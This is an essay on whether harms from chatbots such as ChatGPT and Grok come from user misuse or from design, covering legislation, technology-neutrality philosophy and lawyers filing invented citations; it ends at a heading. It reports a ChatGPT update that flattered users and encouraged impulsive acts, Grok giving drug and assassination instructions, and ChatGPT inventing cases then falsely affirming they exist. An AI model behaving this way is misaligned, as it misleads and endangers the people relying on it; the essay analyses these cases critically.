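# Misuse or design? Who is responsible when AI systems cause harm

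## What the claim says and what counts as misuse

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text. Companies build chatbots around these models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Hundreds of millions of people use them for writing, studying, health questions and company. Lawyers have filed papers citing court cases that chatbots invented, families have sued over deaths that followed long conversations with a chatbot, and users have had Grok edit photographs of strangers to make them appear undressed. In each case, people dispute whether the user or the company that designed the system is at fault.

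One common answer is that the tool is fine but people misuse it. In *We shouldn't blame AI for the stupid things that people do*, the writer Mathew Ingram recalls that the press once blamed the classified-advertising site Craigslist for murders because the killer had found the victim there. He doubts anyone would have blamed the telephone company if the killer had phoned instead. Nobody faults a hammer, which can build a house or kill someone, so he argues that we should "blame the doer, not the tool". In January 2026, DogeDesigner, a poster on the social network X, made the same argument about Grok by comparing it to a pen, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). Musk and X's official account responded by warning users who make illegal content.

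Incident data support the claim. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, all cases where AI systems of various kinds had led to harm, and sorted them by type of risk. It classed 3,828 of them, or 43%, as "Malicious actors and misuse", meaning that someone deliberately used AI to hurt or cheat others, for instance in a deepfake scam. The databases rely on press coverage, so the percentage partly reflects what journalists find worth reporting. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents, the data don't identify a company that supplied or ran the system, so there is no company whose design can be examined. The coding rules also exclude whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse, which they treat as a legal question. The 43% is good evidence that many harms begin with a person who intends harm, but it doesn't show whether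 a better design would have stopped that person.

### Three things that people call misuse

*Malicious misuse* means using a system in order to do harm. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack.

*Inexpert use* means using a system in good faith but without the skill or care needed to avoid harm. In 2025 OpenAI briefly let people share a ChatGPT conversation by link and tick a box to make it visible to search engines. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Google had indexed more than 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal. Although a disclaimer explained the feature, many of these people did not know they were publishing anything.

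*Prohibited use* means use that breaks the maker's terms, whether or not it is malicious or inexpert. Fortune read Grok conversations that had turned up in Google searches. In one, Grok told a user how to make a Class A drug, and in another it gave detailed instructions for assassinating Musk. xAI's terms forbid using Grok for "critically harming human life". A would-be killer and a teenager testing the limits may break the same clause, and a transcript seldom shows why somebody asked. Grok answered both requests, so in those cases the rule in the contract did not restrict what the product did.

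The maker of an AI system writes its terms of use, so it can expand what counts as prohibited use. A company could forbid customers to rely on any answer, for example, and every inexpert user would then be breaking the rules without having changed their behavior. Calling a use "misuse" also matters in court, where OpenAI has pleaded misuse in response to a lawsuit over a user's death.

Researchers classify AI harms differently. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) limits misuse to users intentionally causing harm against the developer's wishes, which excludes inexpert use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also separates "overreliance and unsafe use" from malicious misuse, and includes harm from inappropriate use of AI in a medical emergency in the former category. In *LLM Harms*, Chen, Atkinson and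 colleagues (2025) treat misuse as one of five classes of harm, alongside others such as errors in a model's own output.

*Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) stretches the word much further. Its category of "unintentional misuse" includes a case in which Google's AI Overview feature, which puts a generated summary above search results, recommended human faeces on balloons as an aid to potty training. A parent who sees that advice has typed a question into a search engine and read the reply, and it is hard to see how that differs from proper use. Calling it misuse blames the parent before anyone has examined the product.

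People often take an argument that is sound for malicious misuse and apply it to inexpert use. Ingram's essay is an example. The hammer analogy works for malicious misuse because the killer knows what a hammer does, wants the result and gets it. "These are tools, which do what we ask them to do," Ingram writes. But the same essay discusses an Axios reporter who asked ChatGPT about a coming share sale by the financial company Wealthfront and received a presentation for investors with partly or wholly invented figures. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a *hallucination*. Ingram concludes that the real risk is people who fail to check such answers. That may be true, but the hammer analogy doesn't support it. This case is more like a hammer whose head flies off in mid-swing, because the reporter asked for facts and the tool didn't do what was asked.

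Blaming a person who trusted the answer requires a separate argument about how much checking we can fairly expect. Ingram's argument is that the technology is young and its users should know its flaws. But Ingram also grants that makers should train their systems not to invent things, and that an intermediary may deserve blame if it could have anticipated the outcome. In granting this, Ingram gives up much of the original claim.

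Critics can make the opposite mistake of excusing deliberate misuse for reasons that only excuse accidents. A confusing checkbox is a good reason to be lenient with someone who accidentally published a private conversation, but not with someone who planned an explosion.

### What "design" includes

Developers train a chatbot's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that they first gather and filter training data, when they can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. They then show the model billions or trillions of examples, and whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way.

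A model's way of responding to users comes from a second round of training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The company first trains the model on sample answers written by humans or other models. Then the model writes its own answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

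A *system prompt* is a set of written instructions that the maker attaches to every user's request. In 2025, when Grok began answering questions on nearly any subject with warnings about "white genocide", the company blamed an employee for tampering with its system prompt (Salvaggio, 2026, *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*). Some products also rewrite a user's request before generating anything, without showing the user the changes. The words that produce the picture are then partly the company's, so the comparison with a pen fits less well.

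The maker adds *safeguards* around the model. These measures stop or limit harmful output, and include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. Developers increasingly combine several so that one can catch what another misses, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

The interface comes last. It includes the buttons, the labels and the *default behaviour*, which is what the system does for a user who has changed no settings. One example is the ChatGPT sharing box, which read "Make this chat discoverable" and had a warning about search engines underneath in smaller, lighter text, according to a Fast Company account relayed in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*.

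Several companies may make these decisions. A shop's customer-service chatbot can run on another firm's model, so "the maker" sometimes means a chain of businesses. The decisions also continue after release. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, point out that providers keep changing models, safety layers and system prompts, so the system an inspector examines may differ from the one running a week later.

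OpenAI accidentally showed how much a maker controls the way its chatbot behaves. An update that reached ChatGPT's users by 25 April 2025 made the model markedly more *sycophantic*: it flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of truth or their own good, and even encouraged anger and impulsive acts. The change came from the company, not from people getting worse at using ChatGPT. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Staff changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

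OpenAI did not want this result, and some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used hallucination tests mainly to track progress, and it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. A company that understands misuse as malice will naturally focus its tests on malicious users. OpenAI later promised to treat such behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch.

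### Four questions to ask of a harm

Whether a given harm belongs to the user or to the design depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Would a careful and competent user have avoided it?
2. Could the maker have expected this use?
3. Would a feasible change of design have prevented it at acceptable cost?
4. Does the danger lie in one person's act, or in the act becoming cheap for millions?

A user is more to blame for a harm that a careful user would have avoided, provided ordinary people can take that care. Anyone who read the small print under ChatGPT's sharing box could have left the box unticked. Checking an answer is harder. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that a database with no matching record returns nothing, while a language model still gives an answer when it lacks the knowledge, in prose as fluent as when it is right. The user therefore needs another source to check against,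 which a lawyer has for court cases but a person with a strange pain at night may not.

*Foreseeable misuse* is use outside a product's intended purpose that the maker could reasonably have expected, such as standing on a chair. The concept matters because people regularly use products in ways their designers never recommended, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar one. However, being able to foresee a misuse does not by itself put a maker at fault, since every manufacturer of kitchen knives can foresee that someone might use one in a stabbing.

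The knife maker's defence is that a knife too blunt to stab with would be useless in a kitchen. That defence fails when a product has what product law calls a *design defect*, a danger built into every unit that a reasonable design would have avoided or reduced. The sharing box was easy to fix. OpenAI at first defended its label as "sufficiently clear", then withdrew the option because it created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things", as its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said in a statement quoted in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* (Willison, 2025). The company lost only a short-lived experiment in helping people find useful conversations. Other remedies have larger drawbacks. For example, a filter strict enough to stop every question about making drugs would also block questions from chemistry students.

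Comparisons between AI systems and hand tools break down because of scale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example that one person can use a car as a weapon today, but with automation might use a fleet. Scale matters for accidents too. Suppose that a chatbot's failure seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. Among 1,000 users, that means one case a century, but among a billion it means 10,000 people every year. The maker can predict this annual toll even though each user's risk is too small to worry about. A design change that halved the rate would spare 5,000 people a year, which no single user could achieve by being careful.

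The same calculation applies to malicious users. If one user in 100,000 has a grudge and lacks only the skill to forge a humiliating picture, a free, easy-to-use tool with a billion users would enable 10,000 people to make one. A billion users is plausible. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, and Chen and colleagues cite 700 million by that August.

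A large number of harmed people is not enough to prove that a chatbot's design is at fault. Wider use also brings more benefits, and some of the 10,000 might have come to the same harm without it. But a small improvement that is easy to make is worth more when more people use the chatbot.

### Why blaming the maker need not excuse the user

The four questions can lead to different conclusions about the same event. A careful person would not have ticked the sharing box, and OpenAI could have expected that many people would be careless. These judgments conflict only if responsibility is a fixed amount, so that holding the company more responsible makes the user less responsible.

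Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian while reading a text message. The car's brakes were weak, and the manufacturer knew. The car would have stopped in time if the brakes had been good or if the driver had been watching the road. The driver's responsibility depends on what the driver did, knew and could control, and the manufacturer's negligence changes none of those things. If a stone had instead damaged the brakes a minute earlier, through nobody's fault, we would judge the driver the same way, so the existence of a second guilty party does not itself reduce the first one's guilt.

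A design can still reduce a user's responsibility in another way, by affecting what the user knows or controls. Someone who overlooks a warning in pale grey type is less to blame than someone who reads it and carries on, because the first person understood less about the risk. This would be true even if the pale type were a printing accident.

A victim's loss is a fixed amount of money, so when a court divides compensation between two defendants, their shares have to add up to that amount. Lawsuits may be one reason people talk about blame in percentages, but the percentages are misleading outside the courtroom. The man who planned the Las Vegas explosion is fully responsible for it, whatever anyone concludes about ChatGPT. Whether ChatGPT should have helped is a separate question, and the answer depends on what OpenAI could have recognised in the requests and what other people who ask the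 same things would have lost if ChatGPT had refused.

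## The case for judging uses rather than technology

Mathew Ingram's comparison with a hammer is an everyday version of what philosophers call the *value-neutrality thesis*, which holds that technology is neither good nor bad and that only what people do with it deserves moral judgement. The same knife can kill an innocent person or peel an orange for a starving one. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but Joseph Pitt defends it in detail in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”* (2014). Boaz Miller lays out Pitt's argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* to attack it.

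For Pitt, a value is an endorsement: a person or group prefers some state of affairs, and the preference moves them to act. A bridge does not endorse anything, and Pitt asks anyone who insists that it contains values to point to one on the blueprint. The blueprint gives numbers for the height of the arch and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks either number as a moral value. People also see different things in the same object. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career, so it is hard to say whose values the stadium would contain.

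An obvious objection is that designers constantly make value judgements. An engineer who picks a cheaper way to cast a ceiling has weighed money against safety. Pitt accepts this but considers it trivial, because every human decision involves weighing one thing against another. Pitt also worries that people will excuse themselves by blaming machines. Wayne Iba (2014), in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, agrees that critics should focus on what people do, and grants that much of what people have done with technology is bad.

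Pitt's thesis applies even to guns, so it doesn't depend on a tool being harmless. If the thesis is right, it should also apply to a language model that writes lesson plans for one user and fraudulent emails for another.

### What SB 1047 would have required

In 2024 California came close to regulating AI models themselves, whatever people used them for. Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered only the largest models, those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A company that spent over $10 million adapting such a model could also fall under the bill. When Wiener (2024) defended the bill to two investment firms that July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, no publicly released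 model had used that much computation.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Invented court citations and forged nude photographs were far below the threshold.

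Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

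The attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is up to $10 million or $30 million, plus any damages.

The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted the developer's liability under the bill to a customer, so a company that had skipped its safety tests could not have escaped liability by pointing to its terms of use. But the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

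### The electric motor

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the online-course company Coursera, argued in Time that the bill made a basic mistake by regulating a technology instead of its applications. In an earlier article, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng had defined a *technology* as a tool that people can apply in many ways to solve various problems, and an *application* as a specific implementation that meets particular customers' needs.

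An electric motor, for example, is a technology that can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng thinks it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, because the benefit or harm almost always comes from the application. The motor's manufacturer also cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, so a law that made the manufacturer liable for the bomb would demand the impossible. Ng believes that AI developers are in the same position and that the bill would stifle their work, especially in open source.

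Ng instead proposed laws against particular harmful uses, such as the Defiance Act, which targeted non-consensual deepfake pornography and had passed the US Senate unanimously. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the California Chamber of Commerce, also favoured banning certain applications and punishing bad actors. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, the investor Anjney Midha objected to regulating "the model layer" when the problem was malicious use.

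Laws about uses have the advantage of applying whatever tool someone used. A ban on sexual forgeries applies to the forger whether the picture was made with a large model, made with a small one or painted by hand, and it leaves everyone else free to use those tools. By contrast, SB 1047 would not have covered a dangerous new model that cost $90 million to train.

The bill's supporters answered that it required reasonable care, not a guarantee. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill had no licensing system and did not make companies liable for every catastrophe regardless of fault. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back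 California's AI bill* (2024) quoted a statement by a number of people in the industry that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

Ng's objection about guarantees therefore does not apply to the final text. Ng's complaint that developers found the requirements ambiguous is stronger, because methods for testing AI are so new that two competent engineers can disagree about what counts as reasonable care.

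Supporters also compared AI with other regulated products. Yoshua Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, mentioned cars, electrical appliances and building codes. Ng could answer that a car has a known purpose, so inspectors know what to test. Gary Marcus’s comparison with explosives, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, is harder to dismiss. Explosives have good and bad uses, yet we regulate how companies make them, whom they sell them to and what they must report, not only how people use them.

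Whether a model is more like a motor or an explosive depends on how much it contributes to the harm. A guided bomb's motor is easy to replace, but without an explosive the device would not be a bomb. SB 1047 made roughly this distinction through its exclusions. Deaths would not have counted as critical harm under the bill if the model had only given a terrorist information available in any library. Ng's motor analogy works best for cases that the bill would have exempted anyway.

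Marcus also asked who should pay if a model enables half a billion dollars of damage. If its maker owes nothing, society bears the cost of a risk the maker took for profit. Wiener noted that victims could already sue, because ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs) covers developers whose models contribute to harm. That makes the bill look less radical than its opponents claimed, and it means that defeating the bill did not free AI companies from responsibility for misuse.

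Ng's argument is even less useful as a defence of ChatGPT or Grok, because Ng lists "a helpful chatbot" among the applications of AI. OpenAI trains the model and designs the chatbot, so it makes both the motor and the blender. Rules about applications could cover the sharing box, the system prompt, and an update that makes the chatbot flatter its users.

Ng's proposal protects companies that supply a model for others to build on. It matters most for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of such a model can't switch off other people's copies or see what they do with them. Ng fears that the cost of complying with SB 1047 would have discouraged open releases, which academics need in order to study models and find their flaws.

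Bengio, whose article Wiener's office helped to arrange, discussed an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate sexual images of children. The developer's terms prohibited this, but the developer could not take the model back. If a developer loses control of a model at release, it has more reason to test the model beforehand.

### The veto and the law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and part of the reasoning in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) resembles Ng's. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. In the preceding 30 days he had signed over a dozen bills about specific, known AI risks, which is roughly what Ng recommended.

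But Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This is a reason to regulate more models, or to choose them differently, rather than to leave models alone. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a law about AI models that took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of this law. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had criticised a threshold based on model size, but AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the new law uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

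These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

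SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A company must disclose its precautions and may not lie about them, but it largely chooses what they are. The penalties are also lower. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists a maximum of $1 million. An earlier draft had allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one respect. Under SB 1047, a developer could have argued that a dangerous answer was also available from a smaller company's model. Developers can't make that argument under SB 53, which only excuses information that is publicly accessible from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

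Other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

Federal politicians are still negotiating. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), most obviously laws like SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe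 models. This would go further than SB 1047, whose supporters emphasised that developers would not need permission to release anything.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Juan Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is only worth having if it replaces the patchwork of state rules. In November, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) added that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but that any bill must survive a possible presidential veto. As of December 2026, the proposal to regulate only uses has lost in three states. The debate is now over how strict the rules for models should be and whether the federal government or the states should write them.

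### Which objections to neutrality apply to a chatbot

A legislature can regulate models without deciding whether Pitt is right about the neutrality thesis. Philosophers have raised several objections to the thesis, and some of them apply much better to bridges than to language models.

The most famous objection to judging uses rather than technology comes from Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Winner was answering the maxim that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, not the technology itself. He claimed that the city planner Robert Moses built unusually low bridges over Long Island's parkways so that buses could not pass, which kept Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, from reaching the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but the argument requires only that it be possible. If it happened, the bridges kept people out every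 day without anyone misusing them. More generally, according to AcaWiki's summary of the essay, some objects require certain social arrangements and others merely encourage them.

Winner also distinguished a kind of technology from particular examples of it. Bridges in general do not exclude anyone, even if Moses's did. The same distinction is useful for AI. Language models in general may favour large companies, since few others can spend $100 million on training, but we can't infer from this who is to blame when a user forges a photograph. A particular chatbot is more like a particular bridge. Its default behaviour and system prompt affect every user, and its maker could have chosen different ones.

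Under Miller's test, an object embodies the values of its function if that function is value-laden, certain physical features are necessary to perform it effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. For example, some city benches have high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The furnaces in Nazi death camps had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep the ashes of different people apart, a design that makes no sense in an ordinary crematorium.

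General-purpose models rarely meet Miller's test. The knowledge of chemistry that would help a poisoner also helps a pharmacist, so it has another reasonable justification. But the test is only a sufficient condition, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that a model is neutral. The test gives a clearer result for specific features of a product. If an app had a button labelled "remove her clothes", it would be hard to think of an innocent reason for the label. Some safeguards meet the test too. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse requests for nerve agents has built in a concern for safety, and has shown that it can make the product less neutral when it wants to.

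Pitt would say that this is trivial, because the concern for safety belongs to the company's staff. Miller responds that values in objects last longer than the people who put them there. Moses's bridges were still blocking buses after most Americans had turned against segregation. For AI, the strength of this response depends on how the company distributes the model. Copies of an open-weight model can stay in circulation for years after the developer regrets releasing them. OpenAI can change ChatGPT more easily, and it began withdrawing its flattering update within days.

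Miller also rejects Pitt's claim that machines don't make you do anything. A wall makes people walk around it, and a smartphone tempts its owner with endless small distractions. The objection readily applies to chatbots, since an overly flattering one may tell its user that every idea for using it is brilliant. When a product influences what its user wants or believes, we can't treat the user's choice as independent of the product. Neutrality is even harder to defend for AI that acts by itself. An essay on technology ethics from IEET argues that a technology would stop being neutral if it developed preferences of its own and acted on them.

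Another objection is that some tools make an act easier than others do. People have committed murder with pillows, but guns are "much more biased toward killing people", as Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* puts it. *On Guns and other Devices* likewise argues that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them. Each killer in either society may be equally guilty, but if killing becomes easier, more of the people who are tempted to kill will do it.

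This objection applies more directly to a general-purpose model than the others do, because it holds even if the model has no bias towards harm. A tool that makes all writing easier also makes fraudulent letters easier to write. Pitt can accept this and keep the neutrality thesis, which is about where values are located, not how often people do things. But for a lawmaker who wants to reduce the number of victims, how often people do harm matters more than where values are located.

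But the objection needs evidence in each case. Some people who misuse a chatbot would otherwise have used another tool, and a tool that makes fraud easier to commit may also make it easier to detect.

### Why a neutral tool can still have a responsible maker

If Pitt is right that no object contains values, ChatGPT cannot be guilty of anything. But that would not clear OpenAI, which consists of people who decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. If moral judgement belongs to what people do, as Pitt and Iba both hold, it applies to these decisions as much as to a user's.

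The neutrality of a tool doesn't show that its maker bears no responsibility for its misuse, because the last person to act isn't always the only one responsible. A gun dealer shouldn't sell a gun to a customer who says it is for killing a neighbour. A dealer who did would be partly responsible for the murder, even though the gun was as neutral as any other and the customer pulled the trigger.

The dealer is at fault because of what the customer said. AI companies usually know less about any one user, but they may know a lot about their users as a group. The European Union's rule on foreseeable misuse is also based on what a maker could expect. Miller considers a defender of neutrality who says that engineers shouldn't build death camps because they should expect someone to use them for murder. Miller finds this reason too weak, since it would require the engineers to weigh a death camp's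 bad uses against its possible good ones. That criticism is fair for death camps, but a general-purpose model has many good uses, and its maker ought to weigh them against the bad ones.

Makers' duties to others can also grow as technology improves. Miller gives the example of sprint races at the early modern Olympics, where judges picked the winner by eye. Once photo-finish cameras became available, organisers soon had to use them. By the same reasoning, an AI company isn't to blame for missing a dangerous request that no one knows how to detect, but it can no longer use that excuse once a workable detector exists.

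Pitt reasonably worries that people will blame the machine to escape responsibility. But Miller observes that arms companies escape responsibility by calling their weapons neutral tools, and an AI company can do the same.

### The burden on harmless users

The neutrality view is still right that most people who use a general-purpose tool do nothing wrong with it, and that a restriction aimed at the few who misuse it can be a nuisance to everyone else. Critics of AI often neglect this. Ng gives no figures for the claim that good uses of AI vastly outnumber bad ones, but the claim is hard to doubt for chatbots with hundreds of millions of users.

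Suppose that one in 10,000 questions about toxic chemicals comes from someone who intends harm. A company installs a filter that stops 99% of these questions and wrongly refuses only 1% of the others. Out of a million questions, 100 are malicious, and the filter stops 99 of them. It also refuses 9,999 harmless ones, or about 100 for every malicious question it stops. That many wrongful refusals may be justified for questions about a nerve agent, because a single successful attack could kill thousands of people, but not for questions about a common weedkiller, because a poisoner can find the same information on the label.

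Unlike refusals, safety tests and incident reports mainly burden the company rather than users. A student asking about weedkiller loses nothing when a developer has to test its model. Users would lose out if the rules cost so much that developers stopped releasing models, as Ng feared would happen with open ones. SB 1047's supporters thought its $100 million threshold prevented this, since only the richest companies would have had to comply. Some design changes, such as the removal of ChatGPT's option to make shared chats searchable, also take very little away from harmless users.

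## Lawyers who filed invented citations

Lawyers keep filing papers that cite cases a chatbot invented, even though they train for years to find and check sources, can lose their licence for misleading a judge, and had good ways to look up cases long before ChatGPT existed. This suggests that the harms blamed on chatbots do not come mainly from novices.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Schwartz had about 30 years of experience, but only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from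 the press and his family, and thought it was a "super search engine".

Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) reproduces Schwartz's prompts to ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it produced an argument that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and "the chatbot complied by making them up". In the prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether the argument was correct.

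Six of the decisions the lawyers cited did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and the names of real judges, but its text began by describing Susan Varghese's lawsuit over a death and then described Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight. Another invented decision cited itself as a precedent.

Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury after reading it for style. In March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz looked for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it either. When Castel ordered Schwartz and LoDuca to produce the decisions, they handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and didn't admit this until late May.

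Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and had made false statements to the court, including LoDuca's claim, when asking for more time, that he was on vacation. Castel wrote that if they had admitted what they did in March or April, the record "would look quite different".

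Schwartz at first suggested that ChatGPT had misled him by assuring him that its cases were real. It did answer that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and was in the two main legal databases. But he later said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was invented. The false assurance therefore didn't cause the filing, but it does show that asking a chatbot whether it made something up is a poor way to check.

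Schwartz was new to ChatGPT and aviation law but not to litigation, and he knew of free websites where he could look up a citation and read the decision. The original filing resulted from inexpert use of ChatGPT, and a better chatbot would have prevented it. The lawyers themselves were responsible for the lies they told afterward.

### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting similar cases in April 2025. His database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

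Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October. Of 1,492 cases, 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The rest mostly involved experts, judges and prosecutors. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

The claim about novices therefore holds for most known cases, if a novice is someone without legal training. But the other two in five are too many to treat as exceptions, and they don't all come from small firms that can't afford better tools.

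In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The firm had detailed policies on AI and required training in it, so nobody there could claim, as Schwartz did, never to have imagined that a chatbot could make up a case. Its lawyers had not followed the policies, and a second review also missed the errors, according to Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (2026). Lawyers from an opposing firm found them, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

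Ravinder Dhillon, a senior crown prosecutor in Britain, cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". She may not have set out to use a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report in which the Guardian said it understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, the search engine showed her the invented case by default. She was still responsible for checking it, but it's a stretch to say that she misused an AI system by searching the internet.

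Other courtroom scandals involve no hallucination. Victims of a factory explosion in Texas sued several companies, including 3M, and claimed that 3M's expert witness had used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report. CBS News reported in *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* that one of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding". Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a police officer in England asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would secure the highest sentence and make the judge weep.

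Mathew Ingram's hammer analogy works well for both of these. The user asked for a slanted document. A maker could train its chatbot to object to such requests, but lawyers legitimately need one-sided arguments every day, and a chatbot usually can't tell whether the user is an advocate or a witness who has sworn to be impartial.

### The missing denominator

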